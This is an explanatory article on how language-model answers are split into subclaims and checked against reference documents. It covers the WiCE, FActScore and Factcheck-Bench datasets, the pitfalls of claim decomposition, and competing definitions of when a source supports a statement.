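# Checking model outputs against reference documents, subclaim by subclaim

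## The annotation task and three datasets that shaped it

Many of the long answers that language models write should rest on a source, such as a web page the answer cites, an article it summarises, or an encyclopedia entry on the same subject. To measure how much of an answer its source supports, researchers in natural language processing split the answer into short statements and have people compare each one with the source. Each statement, called a *subclaim*, contains one piece of the information in a longer sentence or passage, the *claim*. The source is called the *reference document*. In the fullest common version of the scheme, annotators label each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. Researchers use the labels to score models and to test software that might one day take over the annotators' work.

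A single verdict on a long answer tells the reader very little, because supported and unsupported statements are mixed together, often in the same sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies written by language models. The average ChatGPT biography had about 150 words and some 35 separate pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. A judge who fails any text containing an unsupported statement will fail almost everything of that length. The paper gives the example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its statements supported and the other with a tenth, which this judge would both score at zero. A more forgiving judge would pass the better one, including its invented statements, and neither judge would tell the reader which statements to distrust.

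### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose a model has generated this sentence about a bridge (the bridge, the engineer and the source are all invented):

> Designed by Ines Marek, the Harlow Street footbridge opened in 1931 as the city's first reinforced-concrete bridge and won a national engineering prize.

The reference document is a short passage from a local history, with numbered sentences:

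> (1) The Harlow Street footbridge opened to the public in May 1931. (2) Ines Marek, then the city engineer, had designed it two years earlier. (3) The bridge is made of reinforced concrete and replaced a timber crossing that a flood washed away in 1927.

In the first step, decomposition, a person or, more often, a language model rewrites the sentence as a list of subclaims that together contain all its information and nothing more. Each subclaim has to make sense alone, so each includes the bridge's full name. Researchers call this decontextualisation. The annotator then searches the passage for sentences that bear on each subclaim, notes their numbers and picks a label.

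| Subclaim | Relevant sentences | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Marek designed the Harlow Street footbridge. | 1, 2 | Supported |
| The Harlow Street footbridge opened in 1931. | 1 | Supported |
| The Harlow Street footbridge was the city's first reinforced-concrete bridge. | 3 | Partially supported |
| The Harlow Street footbridge won a national engineering prize. | none | Not supported |

Confirming Marek's part in the bridge takes two sentences from the passage, because sentence 2 mentions a design but not what it was for. The third subclaim gets the middle label because the passage confirms the material but doesn't state that the bridge was the first of its kind.

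There are several ways to combine the four subclaim labels into a result for the whole sentence. With all three possible labels kept, the sentence can be called partially supported. Under the conjunctive rule, a claim counts as supported only if all its subclaims do, so this sentence does not count as supported. One can also report factual precision, the share of subclaims that are supported, which here is two out of four, or 50%. The result also depends on how the sentence is split. If the list of subclaims had left out the prize, precision would have been two out of three.

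### Support by a document and truth in the world

The label on the prize subclaim means only that the passage doesn't mention a prize. The bridge could still have won one. Annotators judge how a subclaim relates to the reference document, not whether it is true. Min and colleagues define support relative to a given source, because sources can conflict and users have to decide which one they trust. Their annotators judged statements against Wikipedia and were told to ignore every other source, including their own knowledge. If the information was not in Wikipedia, they labeled the statement "Not-supported".

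True statements can therefore be labeled not supported. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Google Books lists the memoir, but Wikipedia did not mention it, so the statement was labeled not supported. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues drew 30 unsupported ChatGPT statements about little-known people, searched the whole web, and found support for three. With a sample of 30, the underlying share could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 27%, so the estimate is rough but rules out a very high share. The share is probably higher where the reference document is narrower than an encyclopedia. In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge Wikipedia sentences against only the one or two web pages that each sentence cites, and they believe that many of the claims labeled unsupported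 are true.

Conversely, a false statement can be fully supported if the source itself is wrong. In February 2012, a group of British students edited the English Wikipedia article on the toaster to credit the invention to Alan MacMasters. A year later, one of them added a biography of this fictitious inventor. The hoax lasted until July 2022. If a model had generated the sentence "Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster" during those years, the task's rules would have required an annotator with the biography as the reference document to mark it supported. A second source might not have exposed the error, because several newspapers had repeated the story.

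A factual precision score is thus always relative to a reference document, so changing the document can change the score for the same answer. How well the score reflects the truth depends on the document's accuracy and its coverage of the subject, which the annotators' labels don't measure.

### Where the method came from

Splitting text into small units of content goes back to the evaluation of summaries. At the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation exercise for summarising systems, judges had to estimate what percentage of a passage's meaning a summary expressed, in steps of 20. They found this hard, and matched their own earlier judgement only 82% of the time. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed counting content units instead, none of them bigger than a clause. For example, four human summaries of the same news all contained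 the unit "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing", and three contained a separate unit for the date of the indictment. A summary scored well if it contained the units that most people had included. Because the score measured coverage, it treated an invented statement the same as a true one that nobody else had included.

The question of whether a text backs a claim has a different origin, in research on textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined entailment informally in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a research network's contest for language software. They said that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text. If any part of the hypothesis could not be inferred, annotators marked the whole of it false, as would have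 happened to the sentence about the bridge. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) took checking against Wikipedia to a much larger scale, with 185,445 claims that annotators had written by extracting and altering information from its pages. It also divided the negative verdict in two. A claim was Refuted if Wikipedia contained something incompatible with it, and NotEnoughInfo if Wikipedia could not settle it either way. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. The FEVER claims were about nine words long and each was supposed to contain a single piece of information, so nobody had to split them. Sentences that people or models write for other purposes usually contain more than one.

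### Three datasets of 2023

Subclaim annotation combines the two lines of work, taking small units from one and a verdict on whether each is supported from the other. Three datasets from 2023 did much to shape its present form: WiCE (Kamoi and colleagues), FActScore (Min and colleagues) and *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues). FActScore is the name of both a score and the data behind it. All three datasets use subclaims as their units, though the papers call them different things, such as "atomic facts" in FActScore and "claims" in Factcheck-Bench.

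| | WiCE | FActScore | Factcheck-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text under judgement | Wikipedia sentences, written by people | Biographies of 183 people, written by three AI systems | 94 ChatGPT answers to questions |
| Reference document | The web pages that the sentence cites | English Wikipedia | Web passages, five per subclaim |
| Annotators | Crowd workers: 5 per item in the development and test sets, 3 in the training set | Paid freelance fact-checkers: 1 per biography, 2 for a tenth of the data | Ten in-house experts, working in pairs |
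| Size | 1,967 claims, 5,377 subclaims | On average 26 to 41 subclaims per biography, depending on the system | 678 subclaims, 3,305 pairs of subclaim and evidence |

The claims in WiCE are sentences written by Wikipedia's human editors, not by a language model, and the labels measure how well the editors' citations support them. GPT-3.5 wrote the subclaims. Kamoi and colleagues gave it six worked examples and told it to segment each sentence into individual facts, then kept only the sentences that it split into two to six subclaims. GPT-3.5 made at least one error in splitting about one claim in twelve, and Kamoi and colleagues corrected the errors by hand in the development and test sets, which researchers use to evaluate systems.

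Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, did the judging after a qualifying test that 23 people passed. Each worker saw the claim, the text leading up to it, and the cited pages split into numbered sentences. For each subclaim, the worker chose a label, ticked the sentences that supported it, and highlighted any words without support. Workers earned 75 cents per claim and took a median of about five minutes. The cited pages average about 120 sentences, or roughly 1,700 words, so five minutes allows one quick reading with several subclaims in mind. Individual workers seem bound to make mistakes at that pace, which is a good reason to have five of them vote.

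FActScore checks biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Min and colleagues prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well and seldom contradicts itself about them. InstructGPT first split each biography into subclaims, and human annotators revised the split. A separate group of freelancers, who listed fact-checking as their trade and had passed a two-hour test, then labelled the subclaims. They could search all of Wikipedia, not only the subject's own page. They earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour, and checking one biography cost about four dollars.

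FActScore has no middle label, so "Not-supported" covers both subclaims that the reference contradicts and subclaims that it doesn't mention. A third label, "Irrelevant", is mainly for statements that depend on an unsupported one. For example, one biography said the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a programme called *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Wikipedia did not support this, so the further subclaim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show was labelled irrelevant, because it would not belong in her biography if she had never appeared on the show.

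Factcheck-Bench has the most elaborate design of the three, and it is the only one to record support and truth separately. Of its 678 subclaims, 661 were worth checking, and nearly all the rest were opinions. For each subclaim worth checking, software ran Google searches and returned five passages. Annotators marked whether each passage supported the subclaim, partially supported it, refuted it or was irrelevant to it. They then judged whether the subclaim itself was true, false or lacked enough evidence. When the five passages were not enough to decide, they searched for better ones, as they did for 222 subclaims, a third of the total. A subclaim can therefore be labelled true even though most of its passages are labelled irrelevant, so anyone who uses the data has to decide which set of labels to use.

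The ten annotators ranged from master's students to professors, and all were familiar with fact-checking. Two people labelled each answer independently and then discussed their differences, with a third joining the discussion for judgements on evidence. If they could not agree, they discarded the case. Each answer took 15 to 30 minutes even with purpose-built software, which largely explains why there are only 94 answers.

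### How the texts were chosen

All three teams selected their material for a purpose, and their selection affects any percentage computed from the labels. This matters most in WiCE. For the development set, Kamoi and colleagues started with 4,545 Wikipedia sentences and kept 739 (16.3%) after filtering. They removed many for practical reasons, such as a cited page missing from the web archive or a citation in the middle of the sentence. Other filters affect the labels directly. One removed sentences that did not split into two to six subclaims, including the simplest sentences. Kamoi and colleagues then ran a fairly weak entailment model on the remaining 1,343 sentences and, to avoid filling the dataset with trivial cases, removed the 604 in which the model classified every subclaim as supported.

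In the published development set, 33% of claims are supported. If all 604 sentences that the model filtered out were also supported, and the 33% holds for the rest, the share before filtering would have been about 63%. This is an upper bound, because the model must have made some mistakes, but it gives an idea of how much a single filter can change the figure. After annotation, another 12.5% of the development claims were dropped because the workers' votes on them were too scattered. The label shares in WiCE are not rates for Wikipedia or any other population of text, and they are certainly not error rates for language models, since people wrote the sentences.

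FActScore requests biographies of 183 people, sampled evenly from twenty groups defined by five bands of fame and four regions of the world. About two fifths of them are therefore people whom the paper classes as rare or very rare. Real users presumably ask about famous people far more often. The mix matters because ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. An average over this sample describes performance on an even spread of fame, which is reasonable to measure, though few users will encounter that spread.

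Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for errors. They started with 45 questions that ChatGPT was already known to get wrong, some from social media posts and some they wrote themselves. The other questions came from a public collection of questions and answers by employees of the software company Databricks. From these they kept only cases where ChatGPT's answer differed widely from the human one and where an automatic version of FActScore found less than 20% of the answer supported. In the final dataset, 38 of the 39 hand-collected questions have a false answer, compared with 8 of the 25 open-ended questions from Databricks. This selection provided the many errors that a benchmark for fact-checking software needs, but it also means the dataset cannot show how often ChatGPT was wrong in ordinary use.

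## What counts as one subclaim

Annotators judge only the subclaims they are given. If the splitting step leaves out a statement, nobody checks it, and if it garbles a statement, the label applies to something that isn't in the original text. Most projects use a language model to do the splitting, so the labels depend partly on how well the model splits sentences and on its prompt.

### Five requirements and where they conflict

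Research teams use different names and slightly different lists, but five requirements recur. For each one, the table shows a faulty split of the invented sentence about the Harlow Street footbridge.

| Requirement | Meaning | A split that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every subclaim follows from the claim | "Ines Marek paid for the Harlow Street footbridge." |
| Complete | The subclaims together contain everything checkable in the claim | A list without the engineering prize |
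| Not redundant | No subclaim repeats another | "Ines Marek designed the Harlow Street footbridge" and "The Harlow Street footbridge's designer was Ines Marek" |
| Understandable alone | A reader needs no surrounding text | "It opened in 1931." |
| One piece of information | No part could be supported while another part is not | "The Harlow Street footbridge opened in 1931 and won a national engineering prize." |

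*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) calls correctness "coherence", completeness "coverage" and the limit to one piece of information "atomicity". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence must be able to settle each subclaim, which rules out opinions.

Each of these requirements is reasonable, but they conflict. Splitting a sentence too finely produces subclaims that misstate it. The invented sentence calls the footbridge the city's first reinforced-concrete bridge. A splitter that separates the material from the rest produces "the footbridge is made of reinforced concrete", which is correct, and "the footbridge was the city's first bridge", which the sentence doesn't claim. It is better to keep the phrase whole, but the subclaim then contains two things that a source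 can confirm separately, which is why it was labeled "partially supported".

Making a subclaim understandable on its own can also add a second piece of information to it. If the city had two Harlow Street footbridges, the splitter might write "the Harlow Street footbridge designed by Ines Marek opened in 1931". An annotator who confirmed the opening date but found a different designer would then have to mark the subclaim wrong, even though it was meant to be about the date.

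Subclaims also have no obvious smallest size. Even "James was born in 1998", which looks like a single fact, can be split into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Magomere and colleagues give this split as a bad example in their rating guidelines, because it loses the connection between the person and the year. They define the right size as whatever the automatic checker handles best, so it can vary between checkers.

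### How a model splits a sentence

Kamoi and colleagues named their prompting method Claim-Split. The prompt begins with a one-line instruction and six worked examples, each with a sentence, the word "Facts" and a list. It ends with the new sentence and the word "Facts", and the model continues with its own list. The prompt doesn't define a fact, so the examples are the main guide to how finely to split a sentence. For experiments on other datasets, the team used a different instruction, which asked for sentences that stand alone, with the wording changed as little as possible, and allowed the model to return a sentence unsplit.

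Magomere and colleagues divide the job into four steps within one prompt. The model receives the user's question, the sentence, and up to two sentences on either side of it. It first discards anything in the sentence that can't be checked. It then rewrites what remains so that it can stand alone. Next, it lists the relations between parts of the sentence, such as cause, order in time, comparison, negation, or the attribution of a statement to somebody. Finally, it splits the sentence, with an instruction to preserve those relations.

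Each step can also be a separate model call. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to compare AI answers to medical questions with published systematic reviews. GPT-5.1 splits the text into subclaims and rewrites them, then a smaller model rewrites any that are still unclear, removes irrelevant ones, and removes repetitions. This costs about 13 cents per conclusion, compared with 35 cents when GPT-5.1 does everything with a medium amount of reasoning.

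### Making a subclaim understandable alone

Decontextualisation mostly means replacing "she", "the company" or a surname with a full name. Jung and colleagues' pipeline also looks for incomplete comparisons, such as a subclaim that calls a treatment "better" without saying what it is better than, and for lost conditions, such as a subclaim that leaves out that a finding applies only to some patients.

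Some subclaims are hard to make self-contained. One WiCE claim describes what "the fresco" depicts. To identify the fresco, a subclaim would have to name the building, and perhaps the wall and the painter, and Kamoi and colleagues point out that this removes some of the benefit of splitting. They prefer to keep the subclaim short and show it with its context. That suits a human annotator who has the right web page open, since a page cited for a sentence about a fresco is normally about the same fresco. It is much riskier when software has to search for the evidence, because a page about another fresco could match just as well.

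### Opinions and other uncheckable statements

Most teams remove statements that no evidence could settle. Magomere and colleagues do this before splitting the text into subclaims. Under their guidelines, a figure for Tesla's revenue in a given quarter is verifiable, while "Tesla is very successful" is not. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the reliability of each part of a long answer. They filter after splitting, using a model to classify every subclaim as objective or subjective and keeping only the objective ones. Filtering after the split is probably safer for sentences that mix fact and praise, because the factual part is already a separate subclaim.

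Jung and colleagues also discard subclaims that don't help to answer the user's question. Their prompt uses the made-up labels "Foo" and "Not Foo" instead of "relevant" and "irrelevant". The idea, taken from earlier work, is that a model will follow the prompt's definition more closely if the label doesn't trigger existing associations with the word "relevant".

These filters affect the score. For example, an answer with six supported subclaims, two unsupported ones and two opinions has a factual precision of 60% if the opinions count as unsupported, and 75% if they are removed.

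It isn't always clear what counts as an opinion, either. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid this problem, but when they examined 30 PerplexityAI statements that annotators had labelled not supported, they found that five were subjective. One was a prediction that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as the characters he played. Wikipedia quotes the sentence from a *Guardian* writer, but PerplexityAI copied it without the attribution. This left only the prediction, rather than the checkable subclaim that a *Guardian* writer had made it.

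### What gets lost

Kamoi and colleagues had crowd workers check the subclaims that Claim-Split, using GPT-3.5, produced for 700 Wikipedia claims. For each claim, the workers judged whether all the subclaims conveyed the original correctly and whether together they covered everything in it. They rated 97.7% of the individual subclaims correct, and the subclaims were complete for 92.3% of claims. About 60 claims (8.6%) had an error of either kind, and in about 54 of those the subclaims left something out.

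Kamoi and colleagues then sorted 30 of the mistakes by hand. In eight, the model had dropped an opening or intermediate clause, and in two it had ignored a parenthesis. They expected better examples in the prompt to fix such mistakes, but were less hopeful about two other kinds.

Four of the 30 mistakes came from cutting a sentence too finely. A Wikipedia sentence says that the production company selected for a project was Shine Limited, which the former BSkyB executive Elisabeth Murdoch set up "after she quit as broadcaster". Claim-Split produced three subclaims: the selected company was Shine Limited, Murdoch set it up, and Murdoch quit as broadcaster. All three are correct, but they omit the word "after". If the cited page reported that Murdoch founded the company first and quit a year later, an annotator would have to mark all three as supported, although the original sentence would have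 the order wrong. Kamoi and colleagues suggest keeping the founding and the resignation together in one subclaim, which preserves their order but leaves more than one piece of information in the subclaim. A fourth subclaim for the order alone would not be much tidier, since it would have to repeat both events.

The other kind arises when a few words contain two facts. The example is a sentence about Howard, who lives in Camden "with his wife Cerys, a doctor", and their dog Archie, a Jack Russell terrier. Claim-Split's four subclaims were that Howard lives in Camden, that his wife Cerys is a doctor, that the couple have a dog named Archie, and that Archie is a Jack Russell terrier. The phrase "with his wife Cerys" means that the two are married and live together, but the subclaims include only the marriage. A source that placed Cerys in another city would therefore not contradict any of the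 four subclaims.

Omissions like these tend to make a text look more accurate than it is, because an annotator can't mark missing information as unsupported. A distorted subclaim is more likely to make it look less accurate, because the splitter's error is counted against the text.

Experts often disagree with a model about how large a subclaim should be, even when the model has made no outright mistake. The people who revised InstructGPT's subclaims for FActScore split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they found the subclaims too small more often than too large. The rate of faulty claims in WiCE was much lower, at 8.6%, but its workers only had to say whether anything was wrong or missing, so a split that was merely too fine would pass.

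### Subclaims that depend on a false one

Splitting can also create a subclaim that is true but does not belong in the text. FActScore's label "Irrelevant" covers such cases. For example, a sentence in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia lists several programmes and was split into eight subclaims. Annotators marked four as supported, including that Garcia had appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a television show. They marked two other appearances as not supported, and the two statements that those programmes are television shows as irrelevant.

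The two irrelevant statements would probably have passed if judged by themselves, because the programmes exist. The sentence would then have scored six supported subclaims out of eight, or 75%, and the model would have received credit for describing programmes that it had wrongly put into Garcia's career. Leaving the two statements out gives four out of six, or 67%. Counting them as failures gives four out of eight, or 50%, which penalises the model twice for each invented appearance.

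Min and colleagues' published figures show that they chose the strictest option, counting irrelevant subclaims in the total but giving them no credit. Excluding those subclaims would raise ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65% and InstructGPT's from 42% to about 49%. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most, from 71% to about 85%, but for a different reason. Its irrelevant statements often came from search results it had copied about the wrong subject. Asked for a biography of John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes, and annotators marked all four subclaims irrelevant. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained at least one off-subject sentence of this kind, compared with about 1% for the other two systems.

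A biography of the wrong man fails to answer the question, so it is reasonable to penalise it, but a source may well support every word. For a measure of support, it seems better to exclude both kinds of irrelevant statement from the percentage and report their number separately.

### The same text with different scores

All these choices affect the final percentage, and Wanner and colleagues set out to show that the effect occurs in practice. One of their examples is a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Suppose the reference document describes him as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer, and annotators can choose only between supported and not supported.

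| Decomposition | Subclaims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, unsplit | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Mathematician only | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The four single statements, plus "engineer" and "dancer", which the splitter made up | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The last split happens to give the same score as the good one, even though a third of its subclaims are unrelated to the sentence.

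Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people, which Min and colleagues had generated with each of 12 language models, and split them into subclaims in six ways. Three of the methods used prompts from earlier work, including those of FActScore and WiCE. A fourth added a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt, and a fifth extracted pieces by grammatical rules and had a language model turn them into proper sentences. The sixth was their own. The biographies and the automatic checker stayed the same, but the number of subclaims and the average FActScore changed with the method. A score therefore depends partly on the splitter as well as on the model that wrote the text, and two published scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same splitter.

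Their remedy has two parts. One is DecompScore, a measure of the splitter. It uses the same checking procedure as FActScore, but checks each subclaim against the sentence it was split from. DecompScore is the average number of subclaims per text that pass this check, so a method scores well by producing many subclaims that are in the original sentence.

The other part is a better set of examples for the prompt. The philosopher Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts consist of a thing with a property or a relation between things. Linguists following Donald Davidson treat events as things too, so buying a book is an event with a buyer, an object and a time. Wanner and colleagues used these principles to rewrite by hand the decompositions of Min and colleagues' 21 example sentences, so that every subclaim gives one property or one relation between two things. They left out statements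 that something exists, because a sentence about Sherlock Holmes has the same form as one about a real detective. The new examples led to far more subclaims than the other methods, and few strayed from the original. They also led to the best DecompScore.

The number of correct subclaims is a doubtful measure of decomposition quality, because a splitter that wrote every fact twice would double its score. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal number for a given text, and they advise examining the decompositions alongside the count.

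### Questions and answers as units

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) takes the same linguistic idea further and replaces the short sentence with a question-answer pair. In its method, QASemConsistency, each pair covers one link between an event and a participant or circumstance. The sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile" yields seven pairs, including "Who bought something? Mary" and "How did someone give something? With a smile". The questions are in ordinary English, so crowd workers can mark each pair as supported or not without linguistic training, and their judgments agree well.

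Claims are split this finely because even a short subclaim can be partly right and partly wrong. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a news report about a man who had measles when he died, although tests had not yet established the cause of death. A generated summary said that he had died of measles. A FActScore-style decomposition contains the subclaim "The man died of measles", which is unsupported as a whole. The question-and-answer version separates who died, which is supported, from what he died of, which is not. In their data, 27% of the words for events had both supported and unsupported question-and-answer pairs.

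The summary contains several other errors, and its score depends heavily on the method. Only one of the five FActScore-style subclaims is supported (20%), compared with seven of the 12 pairs (58%). But some of the supported pairs contain almost no information ("Who died? A man"), and one gives "a man who died of measles" as the person examined, so it counts as supported even though its answer contains the error. Small units are good for locating a mistake but less convincing as the basis for a percentage, because the result depends on how many harmless details surround the mistake.

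A specially trained model writes the pairs, but its output matches human-written pairs only moderately well, scoring 76 and 72 out of 100 on two test sets. Its training data did not cover sentences such as "John is a musician", which fill most biographies, so Cattan and colleagues had a general language model write the pairs for those. To save annotators time, they first ask whether the source mentions each answer. If it doesn't, every pair with that answer counts as unsupported, so one invented person can produce several errors.

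Bouchard and colleagues found that small units can work poorly when they contain only part of the answer to a question. In one method they tested, a model turns each subclaim into a question, and the model under examination answers it several times. Inconsistent answers suggest an error. The subclaim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good question. Asking for her profession invites several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, and asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, works better.

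### How people rate recent decompositions

Two studies from 2026 had people check the output of newer models, and their results can be set beside those for WiCE.

| | Kamoi and colleagues | Jung and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 and a smaller model | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Text | Wikipedia sentences | Conclusions about medical research | AI answers about people, science and geography |
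| Raters | Crowd workers | Two doctors | Two of the paper's authors |
| Sample | 700 claims | 200 sentences, 469 subclaims | 15 answers, 410 subclaims |
| Correct | 97.7% of subclaims | 96.4% of subclaims | 99.8% of subclaims |
| Complete | 92.3% of claims | 98.0% of sentences | 3 subclaims missing |
| Understandable alone | Not rated | 96.0% of subclaims, which also had to contain a single piece of information | 96.8% of subclaims |
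| Not redundant | Not rated | 90.5% of sentences | Not rated |

The newer models seem to leave out less, although the texts and the raters differ too much for a strict comparison. The 98% for completeness in the medical study deserves some caution, because when both doctors rated the same 20 sentences to test their agreement, they disagreed on six about whether the subclaims captured everything.

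The medical study's subclaims did worst on redundancy, even though its pipeline has a step for removing it. The doctors found overlapping subclaims in 13% of AI-written sentences and 6% of those written by human reviewers. Magomere and colleagues found far more redundancy when they compared four splitting methods. Three of the researchers rated the subclaims for 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's prompt did as well as any on completeness but scored close to zero for avoiding repetition. It also produced trivial subclaims, such as "12 February 2025 is a date."

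The high count may be due partly to the model, not only the prompt. Magomere and colleagues ran the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and got about 11 subclaims from a single sentence of a biography written by ChatGPT. In Min and colleagues' data, where InstructGPT split the sentences and experts revised the results, ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 subclaims. Magomere and colleagues' own method, which used the same small model after special training, produced about 2.4.

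The most serious faults in the medical study were rare, but a careless reader would miss them. One AI answer said that "some studies" of melatonin had also noted reduced side effects from chemotherapy. The subclaim extracted from it was that melatonin "has been associated with" reduced toxicity in some treatment settings. The doctors marked this as unfaithful because it turned a finding from a few studies into a general association. The prompt may encourage such changes, since it tells the model to avoid phrases such as "the review found" and to turn authors' judgements into direct statements. This makes the subclaims cleaner but removes words that show how widely a finding applies.

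In another case, the answer included the statement that a modestly higher risk of lymphoma could not be ruled out for children taking certain arthritis drugs. It also included a hazard ratio of 2.64 (lymphoma occurred at 2.64 times the rate in the comparison group), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 7.51. The subclaim contained the statement without these numbers, so an annotator who saw only the subclaim would not know that the data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one more than seven times as high.

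## When a document supports a subclaim, and when it does not

A reference document supports a subclaim if everything in the subclaim is stated in the document or follows from it. It is usually clear what a document states, but less clear what follows from it, because readers draw both safe and speculative conclusions from the same sentences. The passage about the invented Harlow Street footbridge says that a flood washed away the old timber crossing in 1927 and that the new bridge opened in May 1931. The subclaim that Harlow Street had no bridge in 1929 seems to follow, but the city could have put up a temporary one, so the right label depends on the test in the annotators' guidelines.

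### Three tests of support

Under strict entailment, a document supports a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the document is. The subclaim about 1929 fails this test because a temporary bridge is compatible with every sentence in the passage. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the sources of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies support them. Its instructions reserve the top score for claims that "would have to be fully true" if the selected sentences were true.

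Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a more conversational test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The annotator puts "According to the document" before the statement and decides whether an ordinary reader would accept the result. Min and colleagues class this as a strict definition too, because it requires support for every piece of information in the statement. The test mainly checks whether the statement reports the document faithfully, and only loosely whether the document logically entails it.

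FEVER's annotators had to decide whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true". The main text of the paper by Thorne and colleagues uses that wording, but the guidelines in its appendix have "stronger reason", which could mean merely that the evidence leans one way.

Strict entailment requires that the statement be certain given the document. FEVER's test requires a high probability but sets no figure, and under the "stronger reason" wording anything above one half might be enough. To support a statement, the document must also contain evidence for it. Readers of the passage about the footbridge have strong reason to believe that the bridge has handrails, because nearly all footbridges do, but no sentence in the passage is evidence of them. To keep such statements from being marked as supported, FEVER has annotators select the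 sentences that justify their verdict.

The table applies the tests to three cases from FEVER's guidelines and one from *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026). The last column includes FEVER's ruling where there is one. The other verdicts come from applying each test as worded.

| Source | Statement | Strict entailment | "According to the document" | "Strong reason to believe" |
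|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor won five Academy Awards | The actor won three Academy Awards | Supported | Doubtful, because it misreports the total | Supported (FEVER's ruling) |
| Tenpyo culture is the culture of Emperor Shomu's period | Tenpyo culture peaked in Shomu's reign | Not supported | Probably not supported, as the source mentions no peak | Supported |
| Neil Armstrong was an astronaut and died in 2012 | Neil Armstrong is an astronaut | Not supported | Not supported | Supported (FEVER's ruling, which ignores tense) |
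| Shakira is a Colombian singer | Shakira is Canadian | Neither supported nor refuted | Neither supported nor refuted | Refuted if taken literally, but FEVER's ruling is NotEnoughInfo |

The awards example shows that strict entailment isn't always the hardest test to pass. Anyone with five awards has three, so five entails three, but a newspaper that reported three would print a correction. In the Shakira example, FEVER's ruling conflicts with its own test. Few Colombian singers are Canadian, so the sentence gives a reader stronger reason to think the claim false than true, but Thorne and colleagues told annotators to err on the side of caution. One general question evidently didn't settle enough cases, and the annotators added eleven specific rules after conferring with the organisers.

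Worked examples can also loosen a strict definition. Walden and colleagues' instructions give the top score to the claim that a Microsoft promotional video was 60 minutes long. The evidence is a joke that the video satisfied everybody who wished the sitcom *Friends* were an hour long. Most readers would infer the video's length from the joke, but the claim would not *have* to be true.

### From near-copies to inference

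How much the choice of test matters depends on how often annotators have to make inferences. Kamoi and colleagues took 50 WiCE claims with at least some support and sorted their 127 supported or partially supported subclaims by the hardest step needed to get from the source to the subclaim. They did the same for 50 supported claims from FEVER.

| Hardest step | Example | WiCE subclaims | FEVER claims |
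|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim match | A man "has been using the beach since 1938", in almost the same words in both texts | 3.9% | 10% |
| Near-verbatim match after working out a reference | "His actions" in the statement, a named lieutenant in the source | 14.2% | 28% |
| Direct paraphrase | "Globally" in the statement, "the world's" in the source | 26.0% | 34% |
| Calculation | "More than 185 countries" in the statement, "over 189" in the source | 0% | 0% |
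| Inference | "Young faced Kedzie again" in the statement, an announcement of their title fight in the source | 52.8% | 24% |
| Background knowledge | "United defeated Arsenal 5–4" in the statement, a victory for the "Busby Babes" in the source | 3.1% | 2% |

The remaining 2% of the FEVER claims were annotation mistakes. The example of calculation comes from VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset, where 30% of claims needed it.

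The martial arts example shows the kind of inference WiCE's annotators accepted. The source is an announcement that two fighters will meet for a title, and it mentions that both recently took part in the same reality show, whose results had not come out. To accept "again", the annotator has to infer that they had already fought each other. The announcement also doesn't show that the title fight went ahead. In FEVER, the typical inference is much shorter. One annotator accepted that Wilhelmina Slater is a person because Wikipedia describes her as a fictional character in the series *Ugly Betty*. Even this breaks one of FEVER's eleven additional rules, which forbids inferring that a fictional character is a person, since dogs and cats can be authors and actors in fiction.

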